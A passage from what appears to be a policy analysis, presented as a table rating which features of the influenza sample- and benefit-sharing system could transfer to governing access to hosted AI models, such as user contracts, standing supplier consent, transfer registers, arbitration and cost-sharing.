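| Direct contract with private users | Transferable | It needs no treaty, and the host can keep an account closed until the user signs |
| Rule that companies using a contractor must also sign | Transferable | It stops companies from using exempt universities to avoid payment and review |
| Sharing benefits by public health risk and need | Transferable | Nobody has to work out whose data produced a result |
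| Standing consent from suppliers | Transferable with changes | Data suppliers can agree once to hosted use, but not to release of the data or weights |
| Different duties for different users | Transferable with changes | Payments and benefits can vary by type of user, but safety duties should not |
| Ban on passing material to non-signatories | Transferable with changes | It must cover accounts, adapted models and large sets of results |
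| Public register of transfers | Transferable with changes | It becomes an automatic log of use, mostly confidential |
| Mixed advisory group | Transferable with changes | It needs security and AI experts, and the freedom to publish its findings |
| Scheduled review | Transferable with changes | Models change within months, so reviews every four or five years are too slow |
| Binding arbitration | Transferable with changes | It suits disputes about money but is too slow for suspected misuse |
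| Companies paying half the running costs | Transferable with changes | The host must collect early or hold a reserve, and protect safety staff from pressure by large payers |
| A tenth of real-time vaccine production | Dependent on influenza | Vaccine makers need the network, but can choose another AI model |
| Leverage from seasonal vaccine sales | Dependent on influenza | Few AI users need one particular supplier every year |
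| An established laboratory network | Dependent on influenza | AI hosts have no comparable shared system and compete with one another |
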